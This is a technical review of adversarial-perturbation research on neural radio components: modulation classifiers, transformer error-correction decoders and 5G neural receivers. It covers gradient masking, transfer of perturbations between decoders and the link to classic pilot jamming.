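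They then took one test signal from each modulation and used the fast gradient method to push it towards BPSK. If the network had learned what maximum likelihood uses, the symbols should have moved towards the two BPSK points, but mostly they didn't. The QPSK signal shifted very slightly in the right direction overall, but most of its symbols moved elsewhere. Maroto and colleagues conclude that the network bases its decisions on spurious correlations in the training data instead of on the statistics that define a modulation, and they expect such a network to also be fragile when channel conditions change.

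The finding is suggestive, but the test used only one signal for each modulation, so it can't show how much the result varies. The sign-based method is also crude. It can move each sample only along one of four diagonals, so it could never point straight at a BPSK point, even on a perfect classifier. It could still have chosen the diagonal closest to the right direction, but mostly the perturbation didn't follow that diagonal. *SafeAMC*, by the same researchers, found that perturbations of adversarially trained networks do shift symbols towards the nearest points, so this kind of test doesn't rule out such shifts.

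"Spurious" may also be too strong a word for what the network learned. The network receives several raw samples per symbol, while a constellation diagram shows only the values at the symbol instants after filtering. A perturbation can therefore change the waveform between those instants, or outside the signal's band, without visibly changing the diagram. The shape of the transitions between symbols is a real property of a transmitter, so a network that uses it to recognise signals isn't necessarily relying on an accident of the data. But that shape isn't part of the modulation's definition. A different transmitter filter would change it, and a classifier that depended on it would then fail even without an attacker.

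Classifiers that don't use neural networks can also have this weakness. Maroto and colleagues built one that computes higher-order cumulants (statistics that summarise how a signal's values are distributed) and feeds them to a logistic regression. On four modulations, it scored 97.7% on clean signals. At a PSR of −20 dB, it dropped to 25%, no better than guessing, while their two neural networks scored 48.5% and 27.9%. Their explanation is that cumulants average out Gaussian noise because it is uncorrelated, whereas a perturbation depends on the signal and can shift the averages.

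They also added Gaussian noise 20 dB below the signal after the perturbation, to represent disturbances that the attacker can't predict. The noise made almost no difference, as one would expect from counting dimensions. On RML2016.10a, accuracy under attack was 32.5% without the noise and 33.1% with it. The test didn't include fading or phase errors, which act on the perturbation itself.

The constellation yardstick measures whether a perturbation changes the signal meaningfully, not whether it resembles interference. The optimal perturbation moves each symbol in a direction that depends on which symbol the transmitter sent, while a neighbour's Wi-Fi pushes symbols in directions unrelated to them. Interference is therefore very unlikely to produce a perturbation that follows maximum likelihood perfectly. The perturbations for ordinarily trained networks move symbols mostly aimlessly, so they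 look more like noise on a constellation diagram, even though noise needs several hundred times the power to do the same damage.

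## Channel decoders: a fixed perturbation read as persistent interference

After a receiver turns symbols into guesses at bits, the channel decoder has to correct the guesses that noise made wrong. Engineers have had very good decoding algorithms for decades, so researchers can give a neural decoder and a conventional one exactly the same perturbed signal. That makes decoders useful for testing whether a perturbation exploits a flaw in a network or a real difficulty in the task.

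### Codes, log-likelihood ratios and belief propagation

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors. A linear block code turns k message bits into a codeword of n bits, and its name usually gives both numbers, so LDPC(49,24) sends 49 bits to carry 24. A matrix H of zeros and ones defines the codewords. Each row of H is a parity check, which requires the sum of certain bits to be even, so a word x is a codeword if Hx = 0 modulo 2. The all-zero word is a codeword in every linear block code.

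If the received bits fail some checks, the list of failed checks, called the syndrome, helps the decoder locate the errors. LDPC (low-density parity-check) codes have few ones in the parity-check matrix H, so each check involves few bits. Polar codes combine the bits in stages, which makes some positions very reliable and others nearly useless. The reliable positions carry the message. 5G uses both LDPC and polar codes.

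A good decoder also needs to know how far to trust each bit. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) expresses this:

L = log [ Pr(bit = 0 | y) / Pr(bit = 1 | y) ]

Suppose the transmitter uses BPSK, sending +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, and the channel adds Gaussian noise of variance σ². Then a received value y gives L = 2y/σ². The sign of L gives the more likely bit and its size gives the confidence. For LDPC(49,24) at an SNR of 6 dB per message bit, σ² is about 0.26. A received value of 1 gives L ≈ 7.8, or odds of about 2,400 to 1 in favour of a 0. A received value of 0.1 gives odds of only about 2 to 1.

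Belief propagation combines these LLRs with the parity checks. It works on a graph with one node for each bit, one node for each check, and a line wherever a check includes a bit. Each bit sends each of its checks the sum of its own LLR and whatever its other checks have reported. Each check then replies to each of its bits with a message M, calculated from the messages L of the other bits in that check:

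tanh(M/2) = Π tanh(L/2)

The reply is an estimate of the bit, based on the rule that the bits in the check must sum to an even number. One unreliable bit in the check makes the reply weak. After some rounds, the decoder decides each bit from the sign of its total. This is the sum-product version. The min-sum version takes less computation because it replaces the formula with the smallest magnitude among the incoming messages, multiplied by the product of their signs.

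Belief propagation would be exact on a graph without loops, but the graphs of practical codes have them. *Friendly Attacks to Improve Channel Coding Reliability* (Kurmukova and Gunduz, 2024) notes that belief propagation comes close to the theoretical limit for long LDPC codes but does worse on polar codes, whose graphs have many short loops. A neural network therefore has some room to improve on belief propagation for short codes and polar codes.

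### Decoders built from transformers

A code with 64 message bits has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ codewords, far too many to train a neural decoder on noisy versions of them all. *Deep Learning for Decoding of Linear Codes* (Bennatan, Choukroun and Kisilev, 2018) avoids this problem by training the network to estimate the noise instead. The received word is written as y = x·z, multiplied entry by entry, where x is the transmitted word of +1s and −1s and z is the noise expressed as a multiplier. The magnitudes |y| then equal |z|, and the syndrome also depends only on z because the codeword passes every check. The network receives only the magnitudes and the syndrome, so it gets no information about which codeword was sent. The decoder multiplies the network's noise estimate by y to recover the bits.

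Bennatan and colleagues proved that such a decoder has the same error rate for every codeword, so training on the zero codeword is enough. The proof requires the channel to treat the two bit values symmetrically:

Pr[Y = y | X = +1] = Pr[Y = −y | X = −1]

Gaussian noise meets this condition. A constant offset doesn't, because it moves both +1 and −1 in the same direction.

Choukroun and Wolf (2022), in *Error Correction Code Transformer*, applied the transformer to this input. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. Their central operation, attention, lets each element of the input draw on a weighted mixture of the others. In the paper's decoder, ECCT, the elements are the magnitudes and the syndrome bits, and a mask derived from H lets two elements interact only if they share a parity check. Choukroun and Wolf trained ECCT on noisy zero codewords at 3 to 7 dB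 and tested it on random codewords.

*CrossMPT* (Park, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) brought the design closer to belief propagation. Its network alternates between updating the magnitudes from the syndrome and the syndrome from the magnitudes. On LDPC(49,24) at 6 dB, CrossMPT got about 1.9 bits per million wrong, compared with 5.6 for ECCT and 8.1 for 50 rounds of belief propagation.

All of these figures are for Gaussian noise. Choukroun and Wolf also tested ECCT with fading and with 16-QAM, and Park and colleagues tested CrossMPT with fading, but none of these tests included a signal from another transmitter.

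### What computed perturbations did to them

In February 2026, researchers tested whether the gains of ECCT and CrossMPT come with reduced robustness. They trained both decoders from scratch for several polar and LDPC codes and tested them at 4, 5 and 6 dB on a million words. They added perturbations directly to the received values, with no channel in between, and used a random vector of equal power as the control.

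The team attacked each received word with the fast gradient method and with 20 steps of PGD. They also computed two universal perturbations, one by optimising a vector over 50 batches of words and the other by principal component analysis of the gradients, as Sadeghi and Larsson had done for modulation classifiers. They measured the average number of words per frame error, where a frame error is a word decoded wrongly.

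For CrossMPT on LDPC(49,24) at 6 dB, that number was 50,000 without a perturbation and 9,800 with random noise. The optimised universal perturbation reduced it to 640, the principal-component version to 340, the fast gradient method to 170, and PGD to 26. The structure of the perturbations clearly matters, since PGD caused almost 400 times as many errors as random noise of the same length.

The team then applied perturbations computed for ECCT to other decoders. The table gives the number of words per frame error for LDPC(121,60) at 6 dB.

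| Decoder | No perturbation | Random | Universal, from ECCT | PGD, from ECCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCT | 11,000 | 3,600 | 800 | 17 |
| CrossMPT | 17,000 | 3,800 | 880 | 55 |
| DDECC | 14,000 | 3,200 | 950 | 73 |
| Min-sum | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Sum-product | 15,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 | 10,000 |

The perturbations transferred well between neural decoders. CrossMPT fell to 30 words per error under PGD perturbations computed for it and to 55 under those computed for ECCT, so the transferred perturbations were nearly as harmful. But the three networks have similar designs. DDECC is a version of ECCT trained as a diffusion model (a network that removes noise in stages), and CrossMPT keeps ECCT's input and its reliance on H. The result is weak evidence about neural decoders with a different design.

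Perturbations aimed at ECCT transfer weakly to belief propagation, which shows that belief propagation doesn't share ECCT's most fragile directions. It may have fragile directions of its own that these perturbations would miss. Finding them is feasible because belief propagation is differentiable. Kurmukova and Gunduz computed gradients through it for the opposite purpose, to find small changes to the transmitted signal that make decoding more reliable. A fair comparison would use the same method to attack each decoder directly.

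Robustness also has to be weighed against ordinary performance. On Polar(128,64) at 6 dB, the sum-product decoder decoded 680 words per error with no perturbation, while the neural decoder CrossMPT decoded 920 even under the universal perturbation from ECCT. CrossMPT was therefore still the better choice against this fixed perturbation. Under PGD, which tailors the perturbation to each word, CrossMPT fell to 49 words per error and sum-product did better, at 560.

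### The power budget does not add up

The team's formula limits the perturbation to

‖δ‖₂ ≤ α‖y‖₂, with α = 0.001

This is a ratio of lengths. Power scales with the square of length, so the perturbation should have a millionth of the received signal's power, or −60 dB. But the text describes the limit as a thousandth of the signal's energy, which is −30 dB.

Both figures, −30 dB and −60 dB, are too small to explain the random control's result. At 6 dB on LDPC(49,24), the received signal has a power of about 1.26 per value, including 0.26 from noise. A perturbation at −30 dB adds 0.00126, which raises the noise power by about 0.5% and lowers the SNR by 0.02 dB. At −60 dB, the noise power rises by five parts in a million.

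Adding a random Gaussian vector to Gaussian noise gives slightly stronger Gaussian noise, so a decoder's ordinary error curve predicts the damage, whatever the shape of its decision boundaries. In Park and colleagues' results for this code, CrossMPT's bit error rate falls 39-fold between 5 and 6 dB. A loss of 0.02 dB should therefore cause about 8% more errors, but the team measured five times as many. The increase is too large to be chance, since one error per 50,000 words and one per 9,800 words correspond to about 20 and 102 errors in a million words.

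A fivefold increase requires a loss of roughly 0.45 dB, which a random perturbation would cause at a length ratio of about 0.15. In the PGD result for the same decoder and code, errors rose from one in 50,000 words to one in 26. If the boundary between right and wrong decoding were flat, a perturbation aimed straight at it would also need a ratio of about 0.15 to cause that rise. For ECCT on LDPC(121,60), both calculations give about 0.1. The flat boundary is a crude assumption, but the agreement suggests that the perturbations in the neural tests may have been far stronger than either stated budget.

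The conventional decoders don't fit this explanation. Sum-product fell only from 15,000 to 14,000 words per error under random noise, about the drop expected at −30 dB. A length ratio of 0.1 would have roughly halved its words per error. The neural and conventional decoders may have received perturbations of different strength, perhaps because the team ran them in separate software. If so, belief propagation's apparent robustness is partly an artefact. The gap between PGD and random noise within one decoder is safer evidence, provided both perturbations had the same length, as the team intended.

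### The best single direction

The principal-component method rests on a short derivation, which also gives a way to examine a perturbation's structure. Let qᵢ be the gradient of the loss for received word i, and let the perturbation be a step of length t along a unit vector u. The team first smooths the loss by averaging it over small Gaussian noise of variance ν². If the loss never exceeds C, they prove that the curvature of the smoothed loss is less than β = C/ν² in every direction. The step therefore raises the loss by at least

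t·uᵀqᵢ − (β/2)t²

The best t for this word is uᵀqᵢ/β, which guarantees a gain of (uᵀqᵢ)²/2β. Averaged over N words, the guaranteed gain is

(1/2β)·uᵀMu, where M = (1/N) Σ qᵢqᵢᵀ

M is the second-moment matrix of the gradients. Its eigenvectors v₁, …, vₙ are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ measure the average squared gradient along each. If u has components cⱼ along these directions, then uᵀMu = Σ λⱼcⱼ². The squared components add up to 1, so this sum can't exceed λ₁, and it reaches λ₁ when u = v₁. The top eigenvector v₁ is therefore the best direction under the bound.

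The eigenvalues show how much the gradients have in common, and their sum is the average squared length of the gradients. If the gradients of a 49-bit code had no preferred direction, each eigenvalue would be about 2% of the total, and v₁ would be no better than a random choice. If λ₁ were half the total, v₁ would capture about 25 times as much of that total as an average direction. The team proves that the error in the estimated direction is inversely related to the gap between λ₁ and λ₂, so when the two are nearly equal, a different sample of words could give a quite different "universal" vector.

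The best t differs from word to word and can be negative, but an interferer that adds the same waveform every time has a single t for all words. To first order, its average gain is t·uᵀq̄, where q̄ is the mean gradient, so its best direction is q̄, which can differ greatly from v₁. Suppose half of the gradients point along +v₁ and half along −v₁. Then λ₁ is large, but q̄ is zero, and a fixed push along v₁ helps as many words as it harms. A large λ₁ means that the gradients share an axis, but not necessarily a sign. One can check whether they also share a sign by comparing λ₁ with ‖q̄‖².

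### A fixed vector meets random data

The team remarks that universal perturbations could correspond to persistent interference or hardware distortion. This is plausible at first sight, because a fixed vector needs no knowledge of the message or the noise. But the effect of a push depends on the transmitted bit. A negative push moves a +1 towards error and a −1 away from it. With random data, a fixed vector therefore pushes each bit the wrong way only half the time.

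The symmetry that Bennatan and colleagues used means that, for a decoder of their type, sending codeword x with perturbation δ has the same effect as sending the zero codeword with perturbation x·δ, multiplied entry by entry. Random data therefore turns a fixed vector into one with the same magnitudes but constantly changing signs. In almost any useful code, each bit is 0 in half of the codewords and any two bits agree in half of them, so q̄ and every off-diagonal entry of M are zero. The eigenvectors of M are then single bit positions, and the best direction on random data would be a spike on whichever bit the decoder is most sensitive to, instead of a pattern across the whole word.

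If all the test words are zero codewords, a constant offset at −30 dB moves every value 0.035 towards error. This causes a loss of 0.31 dB, or about three times as many errors on LDPC(49,24). On random codewords, the same offset acts much like noise of equal power and causes a loss of about 0.02 dB.

So it matters a great deal which codewords the team used. Their description of the data introduces a general codeword c and refers to the ECCT and CrossMPT settings for generating the training set, which use only the zero codeword for training but random codewords for testing. The description is unclear about whether the team used zero or random codewords for the perturbed test words, and which they used to compute the universal vectors. The universal perturbation caused 15 times as many errors as random noise, which is easier to explain if the codewords were all zeros. With random codewords,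 the fixed vector could have this effect only if some bit positions were much more sensitive than others.

Kurmukova and Gunduz's experiments offer some indirect evidence on those differences. They also computed one vector for the zero codeword, but to apply it to other codewords they flipped its signs to match. They could do this because their change is made by the transmitter, which knows the codeword. Their method in effect moves power to the symbols that matter most for decoding. For ECCT on Polar(64,32), it reduced errors by only about 10% above 4 dB, so shifting power between positions may not have a large effect on this kind of decoder. (The search may also have missed better vectors.)

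This doesn't weaken the PGD result, because PGD computes a new perturbation with the correct signs for each word. But it does so using the transmitted codeword and the exact noise, which no ordinary interferer has.

Persistent interference is a poor match for a vector that works only on zero codewords, because real transmitters scramble the bits before encoding them so that the data looks random. Hardware distortion is a better candidate, because some kinds depend on the signal. If a transmitter's amplifier weakens certain symbols, it pushes them towards zero whether they are +1 or −1, so the distortion stays aligned with the codeword. An offset added by the receiver's circuits is not aligned in this way.

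A direct comparison would decide the matter. It would use random codewords and give every decoder the same measured perturbation power. Alongside the universal vector, the experimenter would test:

- a copy with the same magnitudes but random signs
- constant offsets
- tones at every frequency, with a new random phase for each word
- bursts of various lengths, starting at random positions

If the universal vector did no more damage than its random-sign copy, only the way it distributes power over the bits would matter. If some tone or burst did nearly as much damage, the vector would have a realistic counterpart. If the vector did far more damage than all of these, ordinary interference would be unlikely to produce its pattern.

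The experimenter could also compare the vector's shape with these signals, but would need to allow for chance. A random vector of 49 values has about 4% of its power in any one tone, but about 15% in the best-fitting of the 24 possible tones, so a vector with 20% in one tone would hardly count as a match. The comparison would also need to account for the order of the bits, because many receivers rearrange them between the antenna and the decoder, which may scatter a burst across the codeword.

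### Bursts and heavy-tailed noise

In *Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning*, Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2018) had already tested a neural decoder on something closer to real interference. They worked with convolutional codes, which compute each transmitted bit from the current and recent message bits, and with turbo codes, which combine two convolutional encoders and are used in 3G and 4G. Their networks are recurrent, so they process the received values in sequence and carry information from each step to the next. The neural turbo decoder roughly matched the standard one under Gaussian noise.

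They then changed the noise without retraining the network. The first change was to noise with a heavy-tailed t-distribution, in which very large values are much more common than in Gaussian noise. The neural decoder made significantly fewer errors than the standard turbo decoder. The second was a model of radar pulses interfering with a 4G link:

yᵢ = xᵢ + zᵢ + wᵢ

where zᵢ is the usual Gaussian noise, and wᵢ is much stronger Gaussian noise that appears with a small probability ρ and is otherwise zero. The standard turbo decoder failed completely. The neural decoder trained only on Gaussian noise did better, and fine-tuning it on bursts improved it further. At a burst variance of 3.5, the fine-tuned decoder beat both of the established remedies, which limit or discard suspiciously large LLRs. At other burst strengths, it came close to the better of the two.

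The conventional decoder failed mainly because it had the wrong model of the noise. Suppose a burst turns a transmitted +1 into a received −3, with σ² = 0.26 as before. The Gaussian formula L = 2y/σ² gives −23, or odds of more than ten billion to one in favour of the wrong bit. A decoder whose noise model included a burst of variance 3.5 on one bit in twenty would calculate L ≈ −1.6, or odds of about five to one, which evidence from the other bits could easily outweigh. Kim, Jiang and colleagues saw this difference when they added a fixed value to the 50th symbol of a 100-symbol codeword. Both decoders made errors around that position, but the conventional algorithm assigned them much higher confidence, which spreads errors to other bits in later rounds.

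That last test applies a very simple universal perturbation, a spike at a fixed position, to the zero codeword. This adequately illustrates how errors spread, but the same spike would make the 50th symbol easier to decode correctly in half of all random codewords.

PGD can produce similar misplaced confidence. It is computed using the transmitted word, so it can increase the magnitude of values that noise has already pushed to the wrong side and reduce the magnitude of correct ones. ECCT and CrossMPT treat magnitude as a measure of each bit's reliability, so they then rely on the wrong bits. Bursts and PGD could therefore exploit the same weakness, even though a burst creates a few very confident errors and PGD makes many small adjustments that all favor the wrong bits.

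The neural decoder tested in 2018 handled bursts better than the conventional one, but the neural decoders tested in 2026 handled computed perturbations much worse. The networks and codes were different, so these results don't prove that robustness to one fails to predict robustness to the other, but they are a reason not to assume that it does. Kim, Jiang and colleagues left small adversarial perturbations to future work. Running their burst test on ECCT and CrossMPT, and PGD on their recurrent decoder, would show how each decoder handles both kinds of interference.

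Later work has only partly extended the range of conditions. In 2024, Kurmukova and Gunduz found that their helpful perturbations also improved a neural decoder for convolutional codes under the same burst model. *Transformer-Based Decoding in Concatenated Coding Schemes Under Synchronization Errors* (2025) studies transformer decoders when the receiver loses its place in the bit sequence. It notes that ECCT was designed for channels without memory, where errors occur independently of the transmitted bit.

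Real interference is often correlated across neighbouring symbols. A radar pulse, for example, usually covers several in a row. Even the 2018 burst model leaves this out, because it treats bursts on different symbols as independent. If the receiver doesn't rearrange the bits, a pulse can hit several bits of the same parity check, leaving few reliable bits to correct the others.

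## Neural receivers for 5G: optimisation that rediscovers pilot jamming

A neural receiver for 5G usually consists of a neural network followed by a conventional decoder. To increase the final error rate, an attacker has to compute gradients backwards through both, and Saini and colleagues found that the decoder makes this harder.

### What the network replaces

In NVIDIA's *Neural Receiver for OFDM SIMO Systems*, a tutorial for the company's radio simulator Sionna, one neural network jointly performs channel estimation, equalisation (undoing the channel's effect on the data cells) and demapping (converting the corrected symbols into LLRs). The network takes the grid of values received at each antenna and the noise power, and outputs an LLR for every coded bit. An ordinary LDPC decoder then turns the LLRs into message bits.

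The network consists of convolutional layers, each of which combines a cell with its immediate neighbours. With the ten layers in NVIDIA's example, the LLRs for a data cell can depend on pilots up to ten cells away in every direction. Training only compares the network's LLRs with the transmitted bits, without running the decoder. The network has no programmed step for estimating h.

Mobile operators have begun to test parts of this design. Deutsche Telekom (2026) reported laboratory tests in which a neural network handled only channel estimation and typically raised uplink throughput by 10–15%. A field trial is still to come. T-Mobile has carried a call over its live network on hardware meant for such models, but TechRadar's *'This is a wow moment'* notes that the companies gave no figures for the AI's performance and expect commercial equipment in 2027.

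Saini and colleagues attacked two receivers in simulation. The Sionna NeuralReceiver has about 4.86 million trainable parameters. Their version of DeepRx, a design from 2021, has about 0.64 million and takes a simple channel estimate as an extra input. *Combining Improvements in Uplink AI-RAN* (2026) describes a newer DeepRx variant that uses neural networks only to clean up the channel estimate and to correct the symbols after equalisation. The results below may not carry over to that variant.

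The simulated link runs from a phone with one antenna to a base station with two, over a standard channel model with echoes. Each block carries 1,392 message bits, which the code expands to 2,784, and the decoder runs ten rounds of belief propagation. The energy per message bit is 5 dB above the noise. QPSK with this code carries one message bit per symbol, so the SNR is also 5 dB. A perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB is therefore 5 dB weaker than the receiver's own noise.

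### Why the obvious attack failed

The obvious attack maximises the error in the decoded message. Saini and colleagues measured this error with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the true bits, and ran 100 steps of PGD to increase it. They also tried a single step of the fast gradient method, and used Gaussian noise of equal power as a control.

All three gave almost the same result. Up to a PSR of −8 dB, the receiver made no more block errors than it did without an attack, and at 0 dB nearly every block failed to decode. Gaussian noise at −8 dB only lowers the SNR from 5 to about 3.2 dB, which the code can tolerate. It was suspicious that an optimised perturbation did no more damage than this noise.

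The explanation is a very small gradient. At the unperturbed input, the gradient of the end-to-end loss had a length of about 10⁻⁷ for the NeuralReceiver and 10⁻⁹ for DeepRx. To find where it shrank, Saini and colleagues applied the cross-entropy after each round of decoding. For the NeuralReceiver, the gradient fell from about 10⁻³ after the first round to 10⁻⁷ after the fifth, where it levelled off at the value found for the end-to-end loss. For DeepRx, it levelled off one round earlier. They attribute the total drop of more than four orders of magnitude to the tanh operations in belief propagation.

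The rule for combining messages at a parity check shows how this can happen. For two incoming messages a and b, the outgoing message M changes with a at the rate

∂M/∂a = tanh(b/2) · [1 − tanh²(a/2)] / [1 − tanh²(a/2) · tanh²(b/2)]

If a = 10 and b = 2, this rate is about 0.0003, so a small change to the confident message has almost no effect. At an SNR of 5 dB most LLRs are large, so most small changes disappear, and the same happens in the next round.

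The tanh operations are probably only part of the cause. The decoder also adds each received bit's own LLR directly to that bit's total, without passing it through a tanh. But the cross-entropy also has a flat region. For a correctly decoded bit with an LLR of size ℓ, its slope is 1/(1 + e^ℓ), which is 0.12 at ℓ = 2 but only 2 × 10⁻⁹ at ℓ = 20. Belief propagation makes correct LLRs larger from round to round, so the gradient would shrink even if the tanh operations didn't weaken it. Saini and colleagues used cross-entropy after every round, so their measurement combines the two effects. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found a similar problem in networks that read voting papers, with no decoder involved. The networks' outputs were so confident that gradients came out as exactly zero, and a different loss solved the problem.

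PGD can still work when the gradient is small, because it divides the gradient by its length before each step. But if the gradient is at the limit of numerical precision, rounding errors can determine much of its direction. PGD then takes full-sized steps in directions that have little to do with the receiver's weaknesses.

Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on it. Using attacks designed to get around the masking, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One cause they describe is a long chain of repeated computation, and belief propagation is such a chain. They also list warning signs, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, or random sampling that finds errors when gradients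 don't. In the 5G experiment, a one-step attack, a hundred-step attack and random noise all did equally well.

PGD started from Gaussian noise in this experiment, and steps in nearly random directions would have left the perturbation looking much the same. Someone who examined its spectrum or constellation diagram might have concluded that the worst perturbation for a neural receiver resembles thermal noise, when the optimiser had failed to find the worst perturbation. A resemblance to noise is informative only if the perturbation does much more damage than noise.

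### Two losses that avoid the problem

Saini and colleagues replaced the end-to-end loss with two others. One adds up the errors after every round of decoding, so the early rounds, where the gradient is still large, dominate the sum. Other researchers had already used this kind of loss to train neural decoders.

The other loss is calculated only from the LLRs that enter the decoder. Each bit whose LLR favours the correct value by less than 2, or odds of about 7 to 1, adds to the loss in proportion to the shortfall. At first, therefore, the loss comes mainly from bits that are wrong or nearly wrong, and its slope doesn't flatten as they get worse. Its gradient had a length of about 10⁻³ for both receivers.

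Saini and colleagues first tested each perturbation on the channel for which they had computed it, which assumes an attacker who knows the channel, the message and the noise. With either loss, nearly every block failed at every power reported, down to a PSR of −12 dB. They then applied the same perturbations to channels not used in the optimisation. The table gives the share of blocks that failed on these channels.

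| Receiver | What the loss measures | PSR −12 dB | PSR −4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | Errors after every decoding round | 0.014% | 77% |
| NeuralReceiver | LLRs before the decoder | 23% | 76% |
| DeepRx | Errors after every decoding round | 0.0014% | 54% |
| DeepRx | LLRs before the decoder | 3% | 72% |

At low power, perturbations computed with the decoding-round loss lost almost all their effect on other channels, while those computed with the LLR loss kept a good part of it. On the NeuralReceiver, the LLR-loss perturbations corrupted half of all blocks at a PSR of −10 dB, compared with −5 dB for the decoding-round loss and −1.5 dB for Gaussian noise. Corrupting half the blocks on DeepRx took 1 to 3 dB more power in each case.

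### Where the energy goes

The perturbations from the LLR loss concentrate on the OFDM symbols that carry pilots. Saini and colleagues point out that the adversary was not given the grid layout. But the optimiser had the network's weights, and the gradient of a network that relies on pilots shows where they are.

It makes sense for a transferable perturbation to end up on the pilots, because they are the same in every block. A fixed pattern on random data pushes each bit towards the right value as often as towards the wrong one, as the previous section explained, but its effects on pilots don't cancel in this way. Interference δ on a pilot p changes a simple channel estimate from h to h + δ/p, and the receiver then applies the wrong estimate to many data cells.

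Saini and colleagues call the resulting direction "channel-invariant by construction" because the pilots' positions don't depend on the channel. But the phase of h varies between channels, so a fixed δ might rotate the estimate on one channel and mostly stretch it on another. The pattern can still work on average without the right phase, because most wrong estimates do some harm.

A simple way to examine this structure is to measure the perturbation's energy in each resource element, the 5G term for one cell of the grid. For each of the 14 OFDM symbols, one adds up |δ|² over all subcarriers and both antennas, then divides by the total to get that symbol's share of the energy. An even spread would give each symbol 7.1%. With random noise on a grid of this size, a symbol's share would typically differ from that by only about 0.4 percentage points, so a share of 9% would stand out. Saini and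 colleagues don't report these shares.

NVIDIA's tutorial still allows an estimate of how much the concentration could matter. It uses the same grid and code length as Saini and colleagues, with pilots on the third and twelfth OFDM symbols. The other 12 symbols, with 116 usable subcarriers and two bits per cell, hold exactly 2,784 bits, which matches the code length, so Saini and colleagues very probably used this layout. A perturbation with all its power on the two pilot symbols is seven times as strong there as one spread evenly over all 14 symbols, a difference of 8.5 dB. At an average PSR of −10 dB, it would reach −1.5 dB on the pilot symbols.

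That is also the level at which Gaussian noise spoiled half of all blocks. Both signals would then be equally strong on the pilots, and the 8.5 dB gap between them would equal the gain from concentrating power there. Location probably does not explain everything, however, because Gaussian noise also damages the 12 data symbols. Noise on the pilots alone should therefore do less harm than noise of the same strength over the whole grid.

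The same arithmetic helps explain why the measured gap is much smaller than the 38.6 dB from the random-direction calculation. If the network's most fragile direction lay entirely in the pilot symbols, an attacker would gain 8.5 dB by choosing the right cells and the remaining 30.1 dB by choosing the right value for each of the 1,024 real numbers in them. The right values change with the channel while the cells stay the same, so a perturbation transferred to a new channel keeps the 8.5 dB but loses most of the 30.1 dB.

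The test on unchanged channels more closely matches the conditions of that calculation. There the gap is at least 10.5 dB, because nearly all blocks still failed at −12 dB. Measuring the full gap would require tests at lower power.

### When pilots are the best target

Engineers knew about pilot jamming long before anyone attacked a neural receiver. *Jam Sessions* (Zhang, Melodia and colleagues, 2019) worked out when pilot jamming beats wideband jamming against a conventional receiver. Suppose a packet has K pilot symbols and D data symbols, the transmitter has M antennas, and the jammer has a fixed total energy E.

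If the jammer spreads E over the data, each data symbol receives noise of energy E/D. If it jams only the pilots, each pilot receives the larger amount E/K. The receiver averages over K pilots, which reduces the resulting error in each channel estimate by a factor of K. But recovering the data involves the estimates for all M transmit antennas, so their errors add up. The effective noise on the data is therefore (E/K) · (M/K), and pilot jamming does more damage if

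M/K² > 1/D, or K < √(D · M)

Short pilots are vulnerable for two reasons, since they let the jammer concentrate its energy and leave the receiver little to average.

Zhang and colleagues checked the formula in simulations with two transmit antennas, for which it predicts a crossover at about 495 pilot symbols. Pilot jamming was far more effective than wideband jamming with 4 pilots and about equally effective with 512. They also ran a test with five software-defined radios, but added the jamming to the received samples in software. With 1,024 data symbols, the formula predicts a crossover at √2,048 ≈ 45 pilots, so wideband jamming should have been more effective at every length they tried, the shortest being 64 symbols. Pilot jamming was still more effective with short pilots, which they attribute to the theory's assumption that wideband jamming leaves the channel estimate almost intact.

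A conventional receiver that treats each subcarrier separately gives a rough estimate for Saini and colleagues' grid, with K = 2, D = 12 and M = 1. Since 2 is less than √12 ≈ 3.5, pilots are the better target, by a factor of 12/4 = 3, or 4.8 dB. However, their Gaussian noise also covers the pilots. With power P in every cell, it produces an effective noise of 1.5P on the data, a third of it through the channel estimate. The same total energy on the pilots alone produces 3.5P, which reduces the advantage over this noise to a factor of 2.3, or 3.7 dB.

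So by simple theory, the choice of cells accounts for less than half of the 8.5 dB. The theory assumes small errors in the channel estimate and a receiver that isn't a neural network, so the figure is only a guide. The rest might come from the waveform. Real channels vary gradually from one subcarrier to the next, and a good receiver uses this to average noise out of its estimates. A perturbation that also varied gradually would survive the averaging, because it would look like part of the channel. Alternatively, the network may rely on pilots more heavily than a conventional receiver. Random noise on the pilot symbols alone, at the same total power, would be the right control. If it also spoiled half of all blocks at −10 dB, the waveform would hardly matter.

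### A jammer that optimises only its power

The *PyJama* experiments of 2024 come close to that control. Ulbricht and colleagues used an optimiser to set a jammer's power in each of 14 OFDM symbols. The jammer sent random Gaussian noise, so the optimiser could choose when it transmitted but could not design the waveform. The receivers were conventional, and the jammer's signal passed through its own simulated channel.

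With a single user on the link, the optimiser put most of the power on the pilot symbol. With a few users, a weak jammer mostly attacked the pilots, often those of only one or two users, while a strong one concentrated on the data. With many users, the jammer mainly attacked the data at any power level. Each user in this system has its own pilot symbol, so jamming one pilot harms one user, whereas jamming a data symbol harms everyone.

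Zhang and colleagues' formula predicts roughly the same pattern. A grid with U users has U pilot symbols and 14 − U data symbols. With K = M = U, the formula makes pilots the better target when U < 14 − U, so the jammer should target pilots for up to six users and data for eight. This assumes that each user puts U times the usual energy into its one pilot, as the theory requires. The formula applies only to small errors, so it doesn't explain why a strong jammer switches to the data sooner.

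Changing only how the jammer distributed its power could cause many more errors. On a link with error correction, a jammer as strong as the average user corrupted about 7% of blocks when it spread its power evenly, and up to 90% when it used the learned allocation. In tests without error correction, the learned allocation caused between 1 and 7.19 times as many bit errors as an even spread, depending on the number of users and the power.

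### How far the match goes

This is the clearest match so far between a computed perturbation and a known kind of interference. In the single-user case, two optimisers with very different amounts of freedom, one attacking neural receivers and the other conventional ones, both concentrated their energy on the pilots. Theory also predicts that pilots are the better target in that case. The concentration is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, and any receiver that estimates a channel from a few known symbols is vulnerable at those symbols.

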